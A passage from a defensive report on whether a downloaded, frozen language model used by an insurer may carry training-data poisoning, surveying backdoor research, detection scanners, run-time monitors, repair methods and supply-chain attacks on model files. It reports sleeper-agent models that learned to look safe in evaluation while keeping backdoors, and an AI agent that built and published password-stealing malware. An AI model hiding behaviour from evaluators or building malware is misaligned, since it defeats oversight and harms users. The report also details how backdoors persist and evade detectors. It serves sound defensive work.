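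Das and colleagues treat the model builder as the attacker, whereas most poisoning research assumes an outsider who slips a little bad data past an honest provider. A malicious builder controls the whole training process and can poison as much of the data as it likes. It doesn't need the budget of a large laboratory, because it can fine-tune an existing model and share the result on a platform such as Hugging Face. A provider's account of how it screens its data is useful only if the provider is honest, so a deployer guarding against a malicious one needs evidence from somebody else. Das and colleagues also tried two methods of removing the backdoors. Both reduced the bias, but each either substantially reduced general performance or required a lot of computation.

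### How much poison an attacker needs

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker control of 0.1% of the training text. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that is a billion tokens of malicious text. If attackers needed a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison, because they are trained on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

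One hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, whereas 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained Llama model with 8 billion weights. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

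Gibberish is easy to teach, however, and the figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in models that worked as agents, typing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made them download and run a program from the attacker's server. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, a model with 4 billion weights issued the command on just 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. This harder behaviour apparently needs much more poisoned data, at least with that trigger.

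The rule about absolute numbers also has exceptions. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about poisoned fine-tuning data, describes an attack whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set sometimes strengthens the poison instead of weakening it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the new model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing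 the name Michael and to none of the prompts without it.

Longer training doesn't explain this. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps, and it produced no German. When they used twenty times as many poisoned lists, still with no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%.

Their explanation fits in a line of algebra. Suppose the strength of the hidden trait is

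a × task + b × trigger

where "task" is 1 when the prompt asks for a list of numbers and 0 otherwise, and "trigger" is 1 when the prompt contains the name Michael. In every poisoned example both are 1, so training settles only the sum a + b. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the usual pressure towards small weights then puts most of the trait on the task. A question about something else doesn't involve that task, so no German appears. The clean lists have a task of 1, a trigger of 0 and no trait, which pushes a towards zero and leaves b to account for the German. From then on, the name works in any conversation.

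The team also found this effect in settings quite different from number lists. With 500 mislabelled digits in its training data, each with a white patch in the corner, a small image classifier misread only 9.8% of other kinds of digit when they carried the patch. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, it misread 60.5%. In another experiment, the poison was a set of answers that cheat a task's grading, each paired with an instruction to do whatever passes the grading. Under that instruction, the model's rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when clean examples made up most of the data. The rate stayed flat under a normal instruction.

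Clarke and colleagues found that the same training examples can have different effects when mixed with other data. A provider that tests a suspicious dataset by itself and finds it harmless therefore gives its customers only weak reassurance. The provider has to test the model produced by the full training run.

Inspecting training data can miss an attack. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training text. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models did no worse on standard benchmarks. (Dataset owners can use the same method to check whether someone trained on their data.) Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, similarly tied backdoors to ordinary names using fluent sentences that never contained those names. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues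 (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had a Claude model write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, yet made a small research model misaligned.

So a provider's statement that it screened its training data gives a deployer some evidence, but not proof, that the weights are clean. Testing the weights themselves is a separate problem.

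### What later training does to a backdoor

Freezing a model prevents new poisoning, but it also prevents further clean training that might weaken an existing backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured how much such training weakens backdoors they had put into three small language models. The trigger made each model decline to answer when it should have judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative. Acting as a user unaware of the backdoor, they retrained each model on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics problems with some of the clean examples mixed back in. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked.

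| Model and backdoor | At release | After clean training on the same task | After training on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights, plain | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, plain | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, plain | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| All three models, built to persist | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

The plain backdoors used a fixed trigger of rare tokens and had lost most of their effect by the end. For the persistent version, Cui and colleagues chose the trigger so that learning the clean task would also strengthen the backdoor, which means an innocent user's retraining helps preserve it. When they left the original task's examples out of the last round, the persistent backdoor in the largest model dropped to 67%, but the model also became noticeably worse at the original task. The examples that preserve the original skill therefore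 seem to preserve the backdoor too.

In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a landscape to explain why plain backdoors fade. Each position is a setting of the weights, and the height is the loss on triggered inputs. Ordinary poisoning leaves the model at the bottom of a narrow, steep-sided hole, and the small weight changes from later training unrelated to the backdoor are enough to move it out. Zhao and colleagues built a backdoor that sits in a wide basin, where the same changes have little effect on the loss. They tested it on models with at most 1.7 billion weights.

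In a larger example, whether the backdoor lasted also depended on its design. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a version without the component meant to make it last worked 96.2% of the time at first and 0.0% after another round of safety training.

In these figures, most careless backdoors disappear from models that somebody keeps training. A frozen model keeps any backdoor at the strength it had on delivery, so the relevant column in the table is "At release", where the plain backdoor in the smallest model worked every time.

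That strength depends partly on how the provider trained the model after the poison went in. Providers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Post-training may weaken the effects of poison in the web text before the model reaches a deployer, but no later training can weaken the effects of poison added in the last stage of post-training.

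In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then put them through standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, which is meant to bring out bad behaviour and correct it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger better, and they then looked safe in evaluation even though the backdoor remained.

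Hubinger's team had implanted the backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues thought this gave the attacker too much access, and it isn't clear that a real outsider would ever have it. They poisoned the pre-training text instead. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, and then post-trained them with clean data.

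Three of their four attacks survived. The first biased the model towards a product or a false fact. The second made it produce gibberish after a trigger, on up to 100% of prompts, and survived even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. The third made the model repeat its own prompt, including anything private in it. The fourth was meant to switch off the model's refusals, but ordinary safety training overwrote it. Zhang and colleagues, who trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, suspect that their models were too weak to learn that pattern, because the trigger still changed the output and often turned it into nonsense.

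Souly and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested realistic post-training, and it remained unclear whether poisoned web text could plant a backdoor that controlled something as complicated as an agent's actions and lasted until deployment. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested this by pre-training models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison, then putting them through three stages of clean post-training. For the largest model and its most effective trigger, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. If anything, post-training made the backdoor more effective, since it hardly showed before the first stage, when the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive their instructions.

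Hu and colleagues counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so the chance on a single attempt is lower than these figures. The figures are still a fair measure of what an attacker gains from a widely used agent.

Retraining a downloaded model as a precaution seems a poor way to remove poisoning. It would probably weaken a crude backdoor but leave a carefully built one intact, and the deployer usually can't tell which kind the model has, or whether it has one at all. Retraining would also train the model on the deployer's data, which reintroduces the threats that freezing the model had ruled out.

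### A backdoor with nothing to steal

One of those threats applies only to deployers who fine-tune. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a malicious provider who trains a model to repeat queries from its training data when given a special instruction. The provider releases the model's weights publicly and waits for other firms to fine-tune it on private data. Once a firm puts its fine-tuned version online, the provider sends the instruction and receives queries from the firm's private data.

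The team tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. In a practical setting, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew how the queries began. The defences the team tried either failed or made the model much less useful.

This attack does not apply to a firm that never fine-tunes the model. The backdoor may well be in the weights, but the firm's queries were never trained into them, so it can't recover any of the firm's data. This is one of the few poisoning threats that freezing the weights rules out entirely.

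The exemption is narrow, though. The prompt-repeating backdoor from the 2024 pre-training experiments leaks text from the model's current prompt, and a frozen model routinely processes confidential text. In models with more than a billion weights, the backdoor leaked more of the prompt than a hand-written attack extracted from unpoisoned models. If the insurer's system prompt contains its rules for spotting fraud, such a backdoor can expose them even if no one has fine-tuned the model.

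### How realistic the threat is

Nearly everything above happened in a laboratory. None of the public cases described earlier (Tay, the Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal) involved a frozen language model with a backdoor from poisoned web text. This gap in the evidence makes the threat look less likely than, say, prompt injection, which anyone who can type can attempt.

An attacker could plausibly get the necessary access, though. Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that someone could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in time for the changes to enter the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one open training set, so that attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the set, a larger share than the experiments used. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting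 web text.

A successful attack would also be hard to detect from benchmark scores or normal use. The largest poisoned models in the study by Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. These models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks.

Doubts about whether poisoning works on the largest models are more reasonable than they were once considered, because the evidence on model size is mixed. Experiments that poison pre-training stop at 13 billion weights, far below the largest commercial models. Within that range, larger models mostly look more vulnerable. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers poisoned fine-tuning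 in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and the larger models also picked up harmful behaviour more readily.

However, the plain backdoor that Cui and colleagues used was harder to implant in the larger Qwen model, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that model size clearly mattered in only one of their attacks. Nobody has shown what happens in a full-scale commercial training run. Still, a model with 8 billion weights is well inside the range of sizes that researchers have tested, so the objection has little force for an insurer that downloads one.

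An attacker needs access to the deployed model to use a rare trigger, but trusted people can supply an ordinary one without knowing it. The most effective trigger Hu and colleagues tested was a file path containing the name of a particular company, which an employee of that company would naturally include in a request. It worked even on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. With 0.1% poison in the largest model, this trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare string.

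Keeping outsiders away from the input is therefore least effective against the trigger that works best. But the deployer can control how much harm a bad output does. A poisoned model that only sorts insurance claims into categories can put a claim in the wrong one, which is still a serious problem for the insurer, but it can't download anything. An agent that runs commands with full network access can do much more harm. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, whatever the trigger.

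### When the threat applies

Training data poisoning applies to a frozen model if someone outside the deployer's control could have influenced the training data or training process before the weights became final, and if the deployed system can receive any input the poison needs to take effect.

Almost anyone who deploys someone else's model meets the first condition. A firm avoids it only if it trained every part of the model itself, including any adapters, on data it has good reason to trust.

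Sabotage meets the second condition automatically. Targeted poisoning and ordinary-word triggers meet it whenever users are likely to raise the relevant subject, which the deployer usually can't identify. The deployer could hope to rule the condition out only for a rare trigger, and only by controlling everything the model reads, including retrieved documents and tool results. The insurer can't do that, because strangers write the claims its model reads.

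## Testing a model for poisoning without retraining it

The insurer's model meets both conditions, so the insurer has to deal with poisoning that somebody else may have caused. Cleaning the training data would come too late. Removing poisoned examples from a dataset helps the next model that someone trains on it, but leaves the finished weights exactly as they were. The insurer probably can't get the data anyway. (If the provider ever finds poisoned examples in its archive, the insurer should ask for them, because they would probably reveal the trigger and make a direct test possible.)

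That leaves tests on the finished model. Whoever ends up running them, the options depend on access.

| What the tester has | What the tester can try | What is likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ordinary and adversarial tests; watching outputs at run time | Rare triggers; short or varied malicious outputs |
| Weights, but no training data | Also reconstructing the trigger and reading internal activations | Triggers that are topics or styles |
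| Weights and a trusted reference model | Also comparing the two models | Poison that the reference shares; attackers who know the test |

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction q of the inputs from which a tester draws at random. One test misses it with probability 1 − q, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

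P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If the trigger occurs once in a hundred million inputs (q = 10^-8) and the tester runs 100,000 tests, P is about 0.1%. Raising P to 95% would take roughly 300 million tests. Even if a test includes the trigger, the tester may not notice the poisoning. If the phrase appears in a claim that really is routine, the insurer's poisoned model gives the right answer and the test passes.

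Ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting poisoning triggered by a common topic, provided that the tester checks for the kind of bias the attacker wanted. If one input in a thousand mentions the topic, 3,000 test inputs have about a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

The formula describes random sampling, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on data it held back and finds the accuracy acceptable. The firm then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which insignificant digits of the loan amount to change to guarantee approval. Inputs altered this way might never appear in the bank's test data but still arrive every day after launch.

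### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester with the weights can search for the trigger directly. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, did this for image classifiers, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, groups it with later methods under the name trigger inversion. It works roughly as follows:

1. Pick one of the model's labels, t.
2. Search for a small patch that makes the model answer t whatever image the tester puts it on. The search minimises the model's loss on the answer t plus a penalty for the size of the patch.
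3. Repeat for every other label.
4. Flag any label that needs a far smaller patch than the rest.

A clean classifier will label every kind of image as, for example, a stop sign only if the images are changed a lot. If the classifier has a backdoor, a small patch is enough, and the search finds one.

Language models are harder to test. A program can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word, and there is no short list of outputs to check. The number of possible triggers also grows quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases.

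*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such searches, containing roughly 800 backdoored models made from six originals with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors make a model stop refusing requests, give hostile answers, label harmful requests as safe or disparage a named person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

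In a post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the search is impossible unless the tester knows the behaviour, because any model is full of harmless triggers. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes the model answer in Spanish.

The most effective method was a crude search. The team inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These results overstate how well the search would work for a deployer, because the team included the real trigger among the candidates. If the trigger is a phrase, a deployer who tests only single tokens may never try it.

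Gradient-guided search, which adjusts a string step by step to bring out the behaviour, found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Jailbreaks also made the token ranking unreliable. One small Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe changed its answer for 97% of random candidates, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Measuring how sharply each candidate disconnects the behaviour from the weights that normally produce it helped separate triggers from jailbreaks. According to the post, a search using this measure recovered 42% of triggers.

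Testing identified only the general area of triggers based on meaning. A backdoor the team had tied to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. The backdoor against a named person contained no special word, so a search through tokens can't find it unless the tester already suspects that person.

Hughes and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that their poisoned models behaved oddly. Some were unusually easy to jailbreak, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 points from those of each model's clean counterpart. But a deployer in their scenario wouldn't have the clean counterpart to compare against. They also doubt that anyone would deploy models poisoned this clumsily, so a more careful attacker may leave fewer signs.

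The insurer knows which behaviour to fear, and it could run the crude search on its own server. It would add each candidate phrase to 150 claims that the model correctly does not label as routine, and see which phrases change the label. With 24,000 candidates, this would take 3.6 million runs of the model, which is feasible when each output is a single word. It would be sensible to add phrases common in the insurance trade to the list.

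### Making the model leak its trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does not need to know the backdoor's behaviour in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, collects the output, and picks out suspicious fragments. It scores each fragment by whether the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and by whether the output becomes unusually predictable. Inexact fragments can still be useful because part of a trigger, in some models a single token, is often enough to activate the backdoor.

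*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms. That is a good result for a test that assumes so little. But Microsoft tested models with at most 14 billion weights, and says the method works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. The scanner has more difficulty with backdoors that write varied insecure code. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six such models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

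Some backdoors leave little trace in the text a model produces without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so the deployer of a hosted model would have to ask the provider to run it.

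### Comparing with a model the deployer trusts

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a better-known base model. If the deployer trusts the base, it can subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

Khilar searches this difference for tokens that fine-tuning trained the model to respond to. The method measures how strongly the changes in the model's early layers act on each token, then compares that score with the same measurement on a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The comparison is needed because even two unrelated clean versions produce very similar raw rankings. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

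It named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Then Khilar played the attacker. Adding the detection score to the training loss as a penalty defeated the method every time, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt and normal accuracy stayed the same. Size is another problem. The experiments say nothing about models much above a billion weights, and Khilar cites a different weight-reading method whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. (AUC is the chance that a poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

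Comparing models' answers instead of their weights can find poisoning that has no trigger phrase. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for models that insert an attacker's chosen content when doing one kind of task, such as writing verse. They run the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts from 141 tasks and pick the three tasks where the predicted next words differ most. They then sample full answers and look for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's. Across 216 poisoned models, detection increased with the strength of the attack, and clean models produced few false alarms. An attack that showed up in only 40% of answers would fall below the threshold, and the method can't find a poisoned task that isn't on the list.

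This needs only queries, as long as the service reveals the probabilities of its five likeliest next words and offers the base model too.

All these comparisons depend on the reference model being clean. If somebody poisoned the base model's training text, both models may carry the backdoor, and subtraction removes the evidence along with everything else they share. The insurer can't rule this out because the tampering with its model happened before the developer's first release.

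### Watching the model at run time

A deployer can also monitor the model in use and try to detect the trigger's effect when it occurs. The effect is often conspicuous in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read these activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even though they had not been trained on the trigger.

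Those were controlled experiments, and detection depends on which part of the model is examined. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase planted during pre-training. The signal travelled through parts of the model's internal state that it doesn't normally use to process language, so a monitor looking for signs of French in the middle layers would have missed it. In a similar experiment, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. A monitor could use such features to flag triggered prompts, but disabling them might not stop the backdoor.

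Defenders need less access to a model if they only watch its outputs. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, uses only the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) the model chooses. In an ordinary answer, some tokens have high probabilities and others have lower ones. When a backdoor makes the model produce a fixed sentence it was trained to give, the probabilities stay high throughout. ConfGuard therefore stops the answer after ten consecutive tokens with probabilities above 99%.

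In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and three datasets, the method caught between 94% and almost 100% of triggered answers on average, but it also stopped between 1.4% and 18.6% of clean ones. It increased the time per answer only slightly, from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

Even the lower false-alarm rates would be a problem, because triggered inputs are rare. The Llama model's rate on ordinary chat was 5.3%. If a service handled 10,000 chats a day and one was triggered, it would stop about 530 harmless answers to catch the triggered one. The attack in the tests was also easy to spot, since a tenth of the training examples ended in the same sentence. ConfGuard would be useless to the insurer, because the insurer's model answers with one word and the count never gets near ten.

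### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't become impractical as the model grows. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

The trainer of any classifier can give it a backdoor that a tester cannot detect by sending queries alone. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input carries a valid signature, the model returns whatever answer the trainer chose. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the tester would have to forge a signature. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends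 on the same assumption.

If the tester has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering, the tester would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard or, for a second type of network, a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

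So a clean result from a practical test can't prove in general that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. The theorems don't show that today's language models contain such backdoors, or that the white-box construction works for a large model trained in the usual way. Khilar notes that later work has extended undetectability to some image models. The theorems also concern a trainer who builds the weights, and who therefore has far more power than an outsider with a few hundred poisoned web pages.

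Kaneko proves a more encouraging result for that outsider. Suppose the poison works only through the labels on training examples. Training then turns labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and also get a model that recognises them. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

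Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights matched the theory. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's model recognised new triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's model was nearly as accurate. Both models did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The method requires examples of triggered inputs, but a deployer who has downloaded a suspicious model has none. The proof also leaves out training text that an attacker has optimised against a secret rule, so it may not cover some of the subtler attacks described earlier. The method is more useful after an incident, when the deployer has some examples to learn from.

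### Repair produces a new model

A deployer who is still worried may want to repair the weights. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, ACL 2026) proposes a method, Locphylax, that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The method first plants two new backdoors that produce a harmless response, in a way that draws the unknown backdoor towards the same response. It then trains the model to answer normally when the new triggers appear, which largely removes the unknown backdoor as well.

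On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this reduced the backdoors' average success rate from over 90% to 4.41%, with little change in accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left success rates of about 90% on two of the models and 41% on the third. Plain backdoors in the smaller models described earlier faded more than this.

Lin and colleagues could measure their success because they knew the triggers. The insurer doesn't know them, so it would have no direct way to tell whether a repair had worked. A malicious trainer can also prepare the model to resist repair. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that its outputs stay the same but further gradient descent, the usual training procedure, doesn't change it.

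Pruning, which removes parts of a model, is no safer as a general remedy. In the *ToxScreen* experiments, removing half the attention heads or layers reduced the refusal backdoors' average success from about 21% to 10% or less, but it also lowered the models' general performance by about a quarter. Under heavier pruning, the backdoors that made answers hostile became more effective.

Any repair of this kind also unfreezes the model and makes the deployer one of its trainers. The deployer then has to account for the repair data, repeat the accuracy and safety tests, and reassess the model before freezing it again. A deployer without a machine-learning team is usually better off replacing a suspect model.

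### Limiting the damage from a backdoor nobody found

Some protections work even if no one detects the poison. The most dependable is to restrict what the model can do. The insurer's model only needs to read a claim and return a category. If the surrounding software doesn't let it approve payments, change records or reach the internet, no trigger can make it do so. For agents, OWASP recommends checking a generated plan against policy before carrying it out. Ordinary code should do that check, using fixed rules that text in the claim can't influence.

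Independent checks on outputs limit the remaining harm. The insurer could require a person to review every claim above a certain amount, whatever the model's output, and a random sample of the smaller claims the model marks as routine. If staff check 5% of routine claims and a gang submits 20 fraudulent ones, the earlier formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, that at least one gets checked. The staff still have to recognise the fraud, and they should choose the sample without using the model.

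A second model from another source can check every claim. If both must agree before a claim counts as routine, an attacker needs a phrase that fools both. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model don't provide this protection, because they can share a backdoor. Even unrelated models may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

Disagreements between the models also cost money. Wang and colleagues tested Cleangen, a defence that compares a model's word probabilities with those of a second model. On one dataset, it flagged 54% of clean answers on average. Comparing final categories should raise fewer false alarms, but the insurer would have to measure the rate on its own claims.

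For images and other numerical inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a different safeguard, which adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. This cancels triggers that depend on very small changes to the input. It fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise, and too much noise makes the model's normal answers less accurate.

Finally, the deployer needs a plan for replacing the model. The insurer should keep a tested alternative ready, even if that is a manual process, and decide in advance who can switch the model off and on what evidence. It should also keep past inputs and outputs for as long as its privacy rules permit. If a trigger is discovered, staff can search old claims for it and reopen the ones it affected.

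### What a clean result allows the assessor to write

A clean scan should lower suspicion more when the scan covers more of the plausible attacks. Suppose the insurer put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before testing, a figure invented for illustration. If every plausible backdoor were of the kind that Microsoft's scanner found in 36 of 41 cases, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 0.12%. If half were of kinds the scanner can't find, the chance would fall only to about 0.56%. The assessor therefore has to state which kinds of trigger the test could have found.

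If a model has no failures on 100,000 randomly chosen claims in ordinary testing, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on similar claims is below about 0.003%. That figure doesn't apply to claims written by someone who knows the trigger.

"The model is free of backdoors" is therefore never a justified conclusion. For the insurer, a defensible entry would look something like this:

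> On the stated date, we tested the weights that match the recorded hash. A trigger scan and a search of 24,000 candidate phrases found no phrase that made the model mark non-routine claims as routine. These tests could have found short, fixed triggers, but they could not rule out triggers based on topic or style, longer phrases outside the search, or a backdoor designed to evade them. We had no trusted reference model. The remaining risk is acceptable only while the model cannot approve payments and staff continue to check a random 5% of routine claims. We will repeat the tests if the weights change or a better method becomes available.

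## Model files and weights altered after training

The insurer's test results apply only to weights that match the hash it recorded. Someone may alter the model before or after the insurer records that hash. After the provider's last training step, the model goes through a public repository, often through people who repackage it or convert it to a smaller format, and then onto a server's disk and into its memory. An attacker can interfere at any of these points.

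Most of these changes are easier to find than poisoned training data, because the deployer has an original to compare the altered model with.

### Impostor models and files that run code

The simplest attack doesn't touch the real model. The attacker publishes something else under a similar name and waits for people to download it.

In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a malicious repository impersonating OpenAI's Privacy Filter among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker imitated the original's name, copied its description almost word for word, and included a script that downloaded and ran data-stealing malware on Windows machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository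 Typosquats OpenAI*, the repository had more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but both figures were almost certainly inflated. A deployer who picks the most popular copy of a model may therefore pick a malicious one.

A fake model doesn't need to contain a model at all. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026) describes fake copies of Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. One of the most popular had no neural network. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by the security firm JFrog on a fake Llama model that an AI agent built and published in November. Instead of weights, it contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The agent leaked its own keys by testing the fake on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the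 same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.

The fake Llama model's configuration file pointed to Python code in the same repository. Loading software runs such code if the user switches on a setting called trust_remote_code, and here it would have run before the software read any weights. Some weight formats carry a similar risk. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, warns that Python's pickle format can execute arbitrary code while a program loads the file. It recommends banning such formats in favour of safer ones such as ONNX. The ban should also cover pickle files used only as an intermediate step in conversion, since they can still infect the machine that converts them.

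These attacks target the computer rather than the model's answers, so an accuracy test won't reveal them. The attacker needs only an account on the repository and a deployer who downloads the wrong files. Warning signs include an unfamiliar publisher, scripts missing from the provider's own release, and a supposed model that has no weights.

The insurer should follow the link from the provider's own website and leave `trust_remote_code` off. It should load a new model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, and watch for network connections. It also has to keep its loading software up to date. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw that let malicious models run code.

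### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as a single piece of text, with markers that show who wrote each part. A small program called a chat template assembles this text on every call. The template usually comes with the model, and GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own hardware, stores it in the same file as the weights.

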